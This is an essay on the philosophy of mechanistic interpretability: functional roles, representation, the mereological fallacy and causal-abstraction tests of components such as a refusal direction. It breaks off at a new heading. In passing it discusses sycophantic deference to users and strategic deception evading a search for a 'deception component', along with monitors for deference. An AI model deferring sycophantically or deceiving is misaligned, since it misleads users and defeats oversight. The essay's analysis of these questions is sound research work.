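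Adding to the residual stream doesn't by itself give a component a distinct role, because the sum is the same whichever component supplies which share. A component belongs to a mechanism only if particular later components respond to what it adds. In the circuit that continues a repeated pattern, the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer and the two could not swap places. Timing can also rule out a role. For example, a component that becomes active only after the model has written "I can't help with that" didn't make it start refusing.

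Craver also points out that we can describe the same activity with more or less of its surroundings. We can say that the heart contracts, expels blood, pumps it around the body, or distributes oxygen, but it does only the first of these by itself. Similarly, we might say that an attention head writes along r, makes compliant openings less likely, or makes the model refuse. If fine-tuning stopped later layers from responding to r, only the first of these descriptions would still be true.

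These restrictions don't determine which capacity we should explain. Craver accepts that the choice depends on our interests, and that heart sounds have a role in diagnosis. Diseases have mechanisms too, so a component could have a role in how a jailbreak works, even if training never favoured it for that. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* objects that if functions depend on our perspective, the levels of a mechanism must too, so Craver cannot treat those levels as simply real. But once a role claim names a capacity, such as refusing harmful requests, whether r contributes to that capacity depends on the network and not on our interests.

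A part with a function in Cummins's sense, unlike one with a proper function, seems unable to malfunction. Craver answers that we can still recognise a broken kidney by its position and connections, and judge it by what kidneys generally do. After a bad update, researchers could likewise identify a component by its place in the network and compare it with the same component in an earlier copy. The comparison would reveal a malfunction only if they had reason to treat the earlier copy as the standard.

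### Representation or relay?

A component that satisfies the refusal clauses may not represent anything. William Ramsey raised this kind of doubt about cognitive science in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). In its opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he compares many newer theories of the mind to Copernicus's astronomy, which kept Ptolemy's solid spheres after they had lost their function. The spheres had held the stars in formation as they circled the earth, but in Copernicus's system the stars stood still. Ramsey thinks these newer theories have kept representations in the same way, and that the word "representation" often means little more than an inner state with effects. In *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2015) he calls some of these notions of representation "explanatorily vacuous".

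Ramsey's job-description challenge is to explain how a state serves as a representation, including how its content is relevant to what it does. According to Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ramsey denies that a state meets the challenge just by responding reliably to some condition. He regards states that only do this as relays or switches. The immune system, for example, responds reliably to infections, but we don't say that its role is to represent them.

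Component A could be a switch of this kind. Disallowed requests activate it, and it then stops the model from complying. Adding that A represents a request as disallowed doesn't yet help us predict anything new. Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses these cases too quickly. *Representation Re-construed* would count reliable responses as representations, but only in systems we construe as organisms, and it is debatable whether a chat model qualifies.

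A might instead represent an instruction, such as "don't help". A state can cause an outcome without representing an instruction, as the heart's contractions do when they distribute oxygen. Ward proposes that a state represents an instruction only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state that just reliably brings about one specific behaviour is what Ward calls a mere trigger. If A only made "I'm sorry" more likely, it would be a trigger. There would be a stronger case that A represents "don't help" if it also made the model give a wrong letter when it could reply only with a letter, and leave a tool unused when acting as an agent.

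### Yetman's conditions and the Othello board

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, tries to meet Ramsey's concern for states that describe how things are. For an internal state R to represent z, it is enough on this account that

1. R carries information about z,
2. the system can exploit that information,
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

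The first condition uses mutual information, which is how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about R:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

If half the requests in the table are disallowed, whether A is active carries 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of information about whether a request is disallowed. C carries only 0.0003 bits, but that is more than zero, so C also meets the condition. The other three conditions therefore have to exclude most candidates. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody who navigates by it behaves in a way that relates to the ink.

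Yetman's main case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The moves it produced were legal 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on the full range, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. It therefore can't just have memorised a table of positions and replies.

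Yetman thinks good performance is not enough to prove that a system uses representations. A driver who reaches a school by a new route may have a map, but may also have tried every road or made the correct turns by luck. Better evidence comes from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT to read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then added a vector inside the network to change one square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They also found that late in a game the model often computes its move before it computes the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is then a legal move.

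Calling the network's internal states a representation of the board explains more than calling them relays. If they represent the board, we can use the rules of Othello to predict how the network's moves should change when we alter any square, instead of having to list the effect of each state separately.

Yetman's conditions may still be too weak to satisfy Ramsey. An immune response carries information about an infection, and the body exploits it to fight the infection robustly. All four conditions seem to hold, so Yetman would have to accept that the response represents the infection or add a further condition.

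A single component that turns refusals on and off is more like the immune response than the Othello board. The claim that it represents harm would explain more if the same activation also guided other behaviour to which harm is relevant, such as how the model answers when asked whether the request is harmful, or whether it adds a warning to a reply. Yetman makes a similar point about the map of Toronto, which helps explain how someone can get between any two points in the city, not just how they made one trip.

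### Evidence about causes and effects

To establish a component's role, researchers need evidence about both what activates it and what effects it has. Attributions based on predictive success or history don't require both kinds of evidence. A rule that mentions the direction r can shorten a description of the model's behaviour even if nobody knows what causes activation along r. A component can also keep a proper function, which depends on its history, after fine-tuning has stopped it from affecting the reply.

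Probes and steering provide only part of this evidence, because neither shows that harm normally causes the activation along r. Yetman describes an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value. The model then generated text about the bridge where it otherwise would not have, including a claim that it was the bridge. Yetman thinks this latent appears to satisfy all four conditions. The steering result alone doesn't establish that, because it shows the effects of an abnormally high activation and not what the latent contributes at ordinary levels.

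For refusal, researchers could patch early activations from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one and measure whether activation along r rises. They could then ablate r on ordinary harmful requests and check whether the model complies.

Attributing a functional role to part of a network also requires testing that part on varied inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers traced this error to neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names. Anyone who had tested those neurons only on photographs without writing would have missed one cause of their activation, even if they had measured the neurons' effects correctly.

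## Whether a part of a network can refuse, defer or want

Suppose an attention head copies a user's stated opinion to the position where a model's answer begins, which makes the model more likely to agree. The head may well have a functional role in the model's deference. Researchers might shorten this to "this head defers to the user". Some philosophers think no experiment could support a sentence like that, because only a whole system can defer.

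### The mereological fallacy

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object when neuroscientists write that the brain believes, decides or remembers things. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to ascribe to a part something that makes sense only of the whole. For example, an aeroplane flies, but its engines don't. Flying is wholly mechanical, so the objection doesn't depend on minds being more than mechanisms. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their earlier book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they think such claims about brains are senseless, not false.

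Applied to the head, their argument would run as follows:

1. To defer is to give way to someone because of their authority or their word.
2. It makes sense to say this of something only if it could behave in ways that show it.
3. A head cannot behave in such ways. It only reads vectors at some positions and adds vectors at others.
4. So it makes no sense to say that a head defers.

The second premise comes from Wittgenstein, who thought that only human beings, and things that behave like them, can be said to see or to be conscious. Bennett and Hacker mean that an animal in pain must be the kind of thing that could show it, even if it doesn't always do so. Someone who defines mental states by their causes and effects, as Lewis does, can reject this premise, since those causes and effects might all be internal. But for the sentence about the head to be true, the head would need states connected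 in the right way to beliefs and wants of its own. It has none, so on Lewis's view the sentence makes sense but is false.

The third premise is hard to deny for a single head. In the example where the calendar lists the meeting on Wednesday, the head may copy the user's "Tuesday" whether the model is yielding to the user's authority or taking their word as evidence. Which of these the model is doing depends on how other components use the copy.

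We need a separate argument for each psychological word that is said to apply only to wholes. Bennett and Hacker accept that a leg can hurt, but they reject most talk of information in the brain. They say that we can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the trunk doesn't contain that information in the way a book does. This seems too strict. Shea and Yetman define representation by how a system uses a correlation, without requiring anyone inside to read it. So a claim about what an attention head represents can make sense even if "this head defers" does not.

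Bennett and Hacker also deny that whole computers think or calculate, because computers don't grasp concepts or follow rules that they know. In their view, saying that computers think is a different mistake from the mereological fallacy, and someone who treats the brain as a computer and says that it thinks makes both. But a current language model can meet their tests for belief more easily than the computers of 2006 could. They say that a small girl shows a rudimentary belief that her father is a doctor when she says so and answers questions about where the doctor is, or a belief about a cat when she looks for it under the sofa. A chat model can answer such questions, and a coding agent can look for a missing file. This sharpens the contrast between the model and the head, though it doesn't prove that models have beliefs.

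Gilbert Ryle described a related error, the category mistake. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor has misunderstood, because the University is the way everything on the tour is organised. Someone who has seen all the components that together make a model defer may be making the same mistake if they then ask which of them is the deference. But Ryle's example doesn't rule out that a single component matters most, just as closing a university's admissions office would stop admissions.

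### Personal and subpersonal explanations

In 1969, Dennett defended ascribing mental states to parts of people. Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that psychologists were then breaking down a person's capacities, such as seeing depth, into simpler ones, such as telling inputs apart, and assigning each simpler capacity to a subsystem. Dennett called explanations in terms of the whole person "personal" and those in terms of subsystems "subpersonal", and argued that both are psychological.

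Dennett answered the charge that psychological words apply only to whole people, not their parts, by arguing that the brain's subsystems behave enough like people for the same words to fit. Bennett and Hacker quote him as saying that part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. They reply that the child makes assertions and points at things, and no part of a brain does either. They also ask whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

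Whether Dennett's answer works depends on how similar the part is to the whole. Our head copies an opinion, and saying that it "sort of defers" adds nothing to that description. A larger circuit might estimate how reliable the user is, compare the user's answer with the model's own, and choose between them. That would be much more like deferring, and the word might help us predict what the circuit does in new cases.

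Critics also accused subpersonal psychology of explaining an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents inside it, or homunculi, which would need still smaller agents inside them. Dennett replied that the regress ends if each agent is less intelligent than the one it helps to explain. For a model that writes the user's "Tuesday" instead of the calendar's "Wednesday", such an analysis might have four levels:

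1. The model defers to the user about the date.
2. One circuit registers the user's date, another retrieves the calendar's, and a third favours the user's.
3. Within the first circuit, a head gives most weight to the word "Tuesday" and copies information about it.
4. The head multiplies and adds numbers.

"Defers" fits the first level and might loosely fit the third circuit on the second level, but it no longer applies by the third level. This is an advantage, because an analysis that ended with a head that defers would leave unexplained how it does so.

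### What "implements" can mean

William Lycan went further than Dennett and identified mental states with states of subsystems. In a passage that Drayson quotes, he says that to have a belief is to have a certain state of affairs obtain in one's "homunctional departments or subagencies". On this view, the belief still belongs to the person, who has it because of what happens in a department, just as fragility belongs to a glass, which is fragile because of its bonds. Similarly, even if the state of one head settled whether the model defers, the model would still be the thing that defers.

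We can therefore say that a component implements a step in a model's deference if

1. the model as a whole defers,
2. its deferring consists of simpler tasks organised in a certain way, and
3. the component performs one of those tasks when the model defers in ordinary use.

A set of components implements deference only if together they perform all the tasks and are suitably connected. "This head implements deference" is at best an abbreviation, and it can mislead, because the evidence for the first condition has to come from what the model does. Bennett and Hacker consider a similar abbreviation, in which we agree to call a brain conscious whenever it is in the state that goes with the person being conscious. They think this would add nothing to the explanation.

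Some philosophers would object to the second condition. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends Dennett's early distinction, but reads it as separating explanations that give an agent's reasons (personal) from those that give only causes (subpersonal), not just wholes from parts. "The model wrote Tuesday because the user decides when to meet" gives a reason, while "It wrote Tuesday because this head copied the word" gives only a cause, as would a complete description of the network. If Hornsby is right, listing the tasks that components perform can't explain why deferring was reasonable. Drayson points out that the two kinds of explanation might still describe the same states, as Donald Davidson thought, though Hornsby and John McDowell disagree with him.

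Many internal states will have no counterpart in ordinary psychology. Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. His examples include states that store the grammar of our language and states that detect edges in early vision. We can't report these states or use them in our reasoning, and researchers could apply the same test to a model. Suppose a circuit registers that the user is a doctor. The state is subdoxastic if it affects only whether the model agrees with the user, and more like a belief if the model can also mention the user's profession when asked and use it to decide which terms to explain.

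### The chess program and its queen

Dennett gave an example of a system that seems to want something although no part of it represents wanting it. The designer of a chess program said a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program represented many things explicitly, but its code contained no line like "get the queen out early".

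A much simpler chess program shows how this can happen. Suppose it looks one move ahead and picks the move that would give its pieces the most available moves if it could immediately play again. It plays White, and each side has just moved the pawn in front of its king two squares.

| White's second move | Moves White would then have |
|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 |
| Pawn to d4 | 38 |
| Bishop to c4 | 33 |
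| Knight to f3 | 27 |

No move that leaves the queen at home gives White more than 38 moves, so the program brings its queen out at once.

Someone searching this program for a part that wants the queen out would find one routine that lists moves, one that counts them and one that picks the highest count. Deleting the counting routine would stop the early queen moves, but it would also change most of the program's other choices. The search could be more misleading in a neural network that had learned to play the same way. Researchers could derive a direction from positions just before the queen comes out, as they did for refusal, and adding it might well bring the queen out more often. But the direction might only track how many squares the queen could reach. Anyone who labelled it "wants the queen out" would then wrongly expect the network to bring out its queen even where this reduced its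 choice of moves.

The chess program wants its queen out only in a weak sense, because it has no tendency to find another way to get the queen out when that would take extra moves. An opponent can still usefully rely on this description in the opening.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) explains such cases using Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of the system stands for that thing, and tacitly if the system merely has complex dispositions that fit it. Some knowledge has to be tacit. A network could look up a rule for how knights move, but it would still need to be able to apply that rule, and it can't have a further rule for every step.

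Smith also discusses AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, some variable presumably records the choice, but perhaps nothing short of the whole system records the reasons. A direction that predicts deference could be like that variable. It would show that the model is about to defer, but not whether it does so because the user is in charge or because the user is probably right. Smith would be fairly surprised to find such a literal search inside a language model's weights, and uses AlphaZero only as a clear case of tacit representation.

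### One variable, several or none

A state of the whole model, such as deferring, could be related to the model's components in at least four ways. In the simplest case, a single variable corresponds to the state, and researchers can read that variable instead of interpreting the model's behaviour. The refusal direction is the best-known candidate for such a variable.

The model may instead have several redundant mechanisms for deferring, for example one for users who state an opinion at the start and another for users who object later. Suppose three mechanisms work independently, and each alone would make the model defer 90% of the time. With all three, it defers in 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of cases, and ablating one reduces this only to 99%. A researcher who tested the mechanisms one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Models' recall of facts seems to be similarly distributed.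 Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The state may also consist of simpler states, each with its own component. To defer, a model might have to register the user's claim, have a different answer of its own and treat the user as the one who decides. A monitor for deference would have to combine readings from all three components, because the one that registers the claim would also be active when the model contradicts the user.

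Finally, as in the early queen example, no separable structure may correspond to the state. The state would then be a pattern in the whole computation, much as a glider in the Game of Life is a pattern with no cells of its own. In the worst case, no method of predicting the state would be much shorter than running the model.

Researchers can't know in advance whether a state depends on a single variable, and the answer may differ from one state to another. Even if refusal does, strategic deception may not, since it requires beliefs about what other people believe and how they will react. A failed search for a "deception component" is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't deceive.

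### What counts as a part

Saying that a direction refuses is even stranger than saying that an attention head does, because a direction is only a way of measuring the activity of a whole layer, much as "how far north" is a way of measuring position.

A direction may not have a single function either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector to produce four different behaviours, depending only on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. One could object that these vectors are artificial, since an optimiser searched for them. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and autoencoder latents are no more natural, and invites critics to define "natural". One possible definition, based on functional roles, would count a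 direction as a component only if earlier layers write along it on ordinary inputs and later layers respond to it at the strengths that normally occur. Hewitt's results don't rule out such directions, but they add to the doubts about relying on steering alone.

The latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on how many researchers give it. In one of Smith's examples, a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents could find the three colours and three shapes, but a larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both sets of latents describe the same activations, but only the set of six shows how the network builds them.

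Circuits are also hard to separate. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by treating circuits as units on which training acts, much as natural selection acts on organisms, but came to think that the real difficulty is saying where one circuit ends and another begins. Anyone who wants to identify a circuit's function by its training history faces the same problem.

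### Is there one right decomposition?

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that each network has one correct set of parts, which Sharkey and colleagues seem to make when they write of carving networks at their joints. A neuroscientist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by the opening of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither level of description is more correct. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does, so the best division may depend on the purpose.

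Several studies from late 2026 suggest that the level of individual MLP neurons is special after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activity. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that in one language model about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A seemingly arbitrary mixture of jobs has often grown out of a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

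Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a model on each pass, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model could use to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. Shone and Dunlap found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

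Neurons have one advantage over directions and latents. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the boundaries between neurons come from the network's design and not from a researcher's prompts or dictionary size. This makes neurons a good unit for describing what the network computes with, but it doesn't make them the right unit for every purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

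Even the number of functions a neuron has depends on how we count them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in response to prompts about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or John the Evangelist. The neuron has two unrelated functions if we count the topics that activate it, but only one if we count its effects on the output. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing", but doesn't think it matters much.

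A complete list of neurons and their jobs would also be too long for anyone to learn directly from it whether a model defers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. To say anything about deference, researchers would have to group those neurons into larger units, and the neurons' individual jobs don't determine which grouping to use. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. Lindsey reports that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components, and that its newer research includes describing models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

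## What interventions can establish

However researchers divide a network into parts, they test claims about those parts mainly by changing them and watching what happens. This practice fits an account of causation called interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, state its central definition roughly as follows:

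X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables in the system stay fixed.

A falling barometer predicts rain, but turning its needle doesn't bring rain, so the needle doesn't cause the weather. To show that X causes Y, an intervention on X has to change Y, and it has to do so through X and not by some other route. A pill changes a patient's expectations as well as their chemistry, which is why medical trials compare it with a placebo.

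It is easy to show that a component has some causal effect on a model's behaviour. Shifting a chat model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change how often it refuses requests, if only because its output becomes incoherent. To learn a component's role in a behaviour, researchers need to know whether the behaviour depends on the component, whether the component can produce the behaviour, and what else it affects.

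### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests whether part of a network is necessary for a behavior. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, but only 10 after researchers ablate the refusal direction r, then most of its refusals depend on r. But many other parts are necessary in this sense. The model would also stop refusing if researchers deleted the step that turns tokens into vectors, because it could no longer process any request.

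Steering tests sufficiency. If adding r makes the model decline to give a recipe for pancakes, then r is enough to produce a refusal given the rest of the network, just as a match is enough to start a fire given oxygen. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, because the model may have other ways to refuse.

Neither test shows that the effect is specific. Suppose a direction makes a model more negative in general. Adding it produces refusals and removing it reduces them, but adding it also produces hostile film reviews and more "no" answers to yes-or-no questions, so "refusal" is too narrow a name for what it does. Researchers who measured only refusals would miss the other effects. Measuring more behaviours can rule out effects on those behaviours, but not on any that were left out.

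A probe shows none of these things, because it doesn't change the network. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, we could work out the letters from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use them for anything. They also report that, on mainstream theories of representation, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature.

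### Causal abstraction

Steering and ablation can show that a component matters without showing what information it passes on. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more demanding test, based on the idea of causal abstraction. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's components has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. The test has four steps:

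1. Write down a high-level model, which is a small algorithm with at least one variable between its input and its output.
2. Map each such variable to a component that might hold its value.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the high-level model on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input. Do the same in the network with the component.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

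The score is called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ N(xᵢ ← sᵢ) = A(xᵢ ← sᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of pair i. N(xᵢ ← sᵢ) is the network's output on the base input after the swap, and A(xᵢ ← sᵢ) is the high-level model's output. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so IIA is the share of the n swaps on which they agree.

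Suppose a chat model refuses harmful requests unless the system prompt permits them. Our high-level model has one intermediate variable, H, which is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise. The high-level model refuses if H is 1 and there is no permission. We suspect that a component c holds H. A request may be harmful or harmless, and permitted or not, so there are four kinds of input and 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

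If c holds H, the network matches the high-level model on all 16 swaps. But c might instead hold the decision to refuse, which later layers carry out. The network would reply to all four kinds of input in the same way under either hypothesis, so we need swaps to distinguish them. Suppose the base is a permitted request and the source is a harmful request without permission. The high-level model still answers, because the base has permission. If c holds the decision, the network refuses, because the swap brings over a decision to refuse. The outputs also disagree when the source is harmful but permitted and the base has no permission. There are two pairs of each kind, so the IIA is 12/16, or 75%.

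That score is less impressive than it sounds because the high-level model refuses after only 4 of the 16 swaps, so a network that answered everything would also score 75%. If researchers had tested only requests without permission, the wrong hypothesis would have scored 100%. The test can distinguish two hypotheses only if it includes inputs on which they predict different results.

A network may also spread a variable over many neurons. For such cases, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction instead. It adjusts the direction by gradient descent until swaps along it match the high-level model as often as possible. To swap only what lies along a direction v of length one, researchers calculate

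h′ = h + ((h_s − h)·v) v

where h is the activation on the base input and h_s is the activation on the source input.

### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a direction can succeed through a route that the network never uses. In their very small example network, one activation, a, always equals the input, which we can take to be 1 or −1, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The output depends on another activation, b, but b is 0 on every input.

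Suppose we patch from the input 1 into the input −1 along v = (1, 1)/√2. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). Its product with v is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The patched activation is therefore

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has set b to 1, a value it never has in normal use. Swapping a or b alone would have had no effect, because b is 0 on both inputs and nothing reads a. Patching along the diagonal direction changes b because the inputs differ in a.

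The network also has a third activation, c, which equals the input. The output is 2b + c. Because b is normally 0, c alone normally determines the output, which equals the input. After the patch, the output is 2·1 − 1 = 1, which is the correct output for the source. The opposite swap also gives the correct output, so the diagonal direction gets an IIA of 100%.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name to ignore, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that MLP using distributed alignment search, and patching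 it closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Patching the whole MLP, including that direction, widened the gap by 8%.

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, and the weights after them turn their activations into only 768 numbers. Changes in at least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, and the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The part they removed had no effect alone, yet most of the original effect depended on it. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same check, since its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

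### The reply to the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov and colleagues discovered facts about how networks distribute information, and that good methods should find such facts.

They also argue that the check on the MLP direction would reject correct directions. In the small network, the correct direction is c, or (0, 0, 1) with the activations in the order a, b, c. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the whole direction gave an output of 5, but this part gave only 1.8.

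However, that result depends on the length of the vector. The part has a length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one. If we scale the part to length one, the output is 5 again and the correct direction passes. But the misleading diagonal direction then passes too, because this network's output responds to changes along only one direction, and the effective parts of both vectors point that way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't identify the correct direction here, though for a different reason. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

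Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% right, so they would say that the search had found nothing. They point out that a patch can close half the gap between two scores by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each had an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

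The low accuracy weakens the GPT-2 example, but it doesn't affect the small network, where the misleading direction scores 100%. Much of the remaining dispute depends on which claim we want to support. Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output, so the causal claim about that direction is true. The claim that the direction has this role is false, at least if a role is what a component does in normal use, because b stays at 0 and c carries the input. Makelov and colleagues accept that this distinction is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the axes we use to describe the layer makes the diagonal direction look like the correct one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

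### Many explanations for one network

Even without illusions, several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons.

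Méloux and colleagues also used swaps to test two algorithms for XOR. An algorithm for XOR can, for instance, check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately. The researchers found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm they tested.

In repeats of the experiment with other networks and logic gates, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits worked in the last few layers alone.

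Some of these explanations may be compatible. A working circuit may still work with one more connection, and two circuits that each work alone may both be active in the full network. More seriously, two different algorithms can both get a perfect score. Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept both as real patterns, but a claim that one neuron's job is to detect "only the first" needs more support than a perfect score.

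Méloux and colleagues consider requiring only that an explanation help us predict and control the network, in which case several explanations can be acceptable. If we want a single explanation, they doubt that choosing the simplest is enough, since rejecting another for having one extra node seems arbitrary. They suggest also checking that the parts an explanation leaves out have no influence, and combining several criteria.

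### Mappings that fit anything

The mapping between variables and activations doesn't have to be linear. A non-linear mapping can find variables that no single direction holds, but with enough flexibility it can find them in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

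1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces unique activations. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input from these activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and after a swap select an activation that leads to the required output. In that case, the mapping performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

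The experiments went further than the theorem, because they succeeded even with networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues mapped language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, and reached an IIA of 100% with a non-linear mapping. Linear mappings came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their IIA rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

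Restricting the method to linear mappings therefore solves much of the problem, but it requires assuming that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, which is not always true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which such a representation realises a causal variable.

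Linear mappings can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical exact copy of an English language model with one extra neuron, which registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swaps along a direction halfway between that one and the neuron's can make the model appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it never does. The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, unlike b in the small network, so checking for dormant activations would not reveal the problem. The paper reports such "parasite features" in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

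It also helps to assign each high-level variable its own, non-overlapping group of low-level variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this is an extra requirement because two models can agree under every intervention even when we don't know where the network represents each variable. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines separate groups with penalties for mappings that ignore real causal influences and with interventions on several variables at once. According to that paper, these measures reduce contrived mappings but do not eliminate them.

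Researchers can also fit the mapping on some examples and test it on others, as Wu and colleagues recommend, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of what training produced.

### Backups and self-repair

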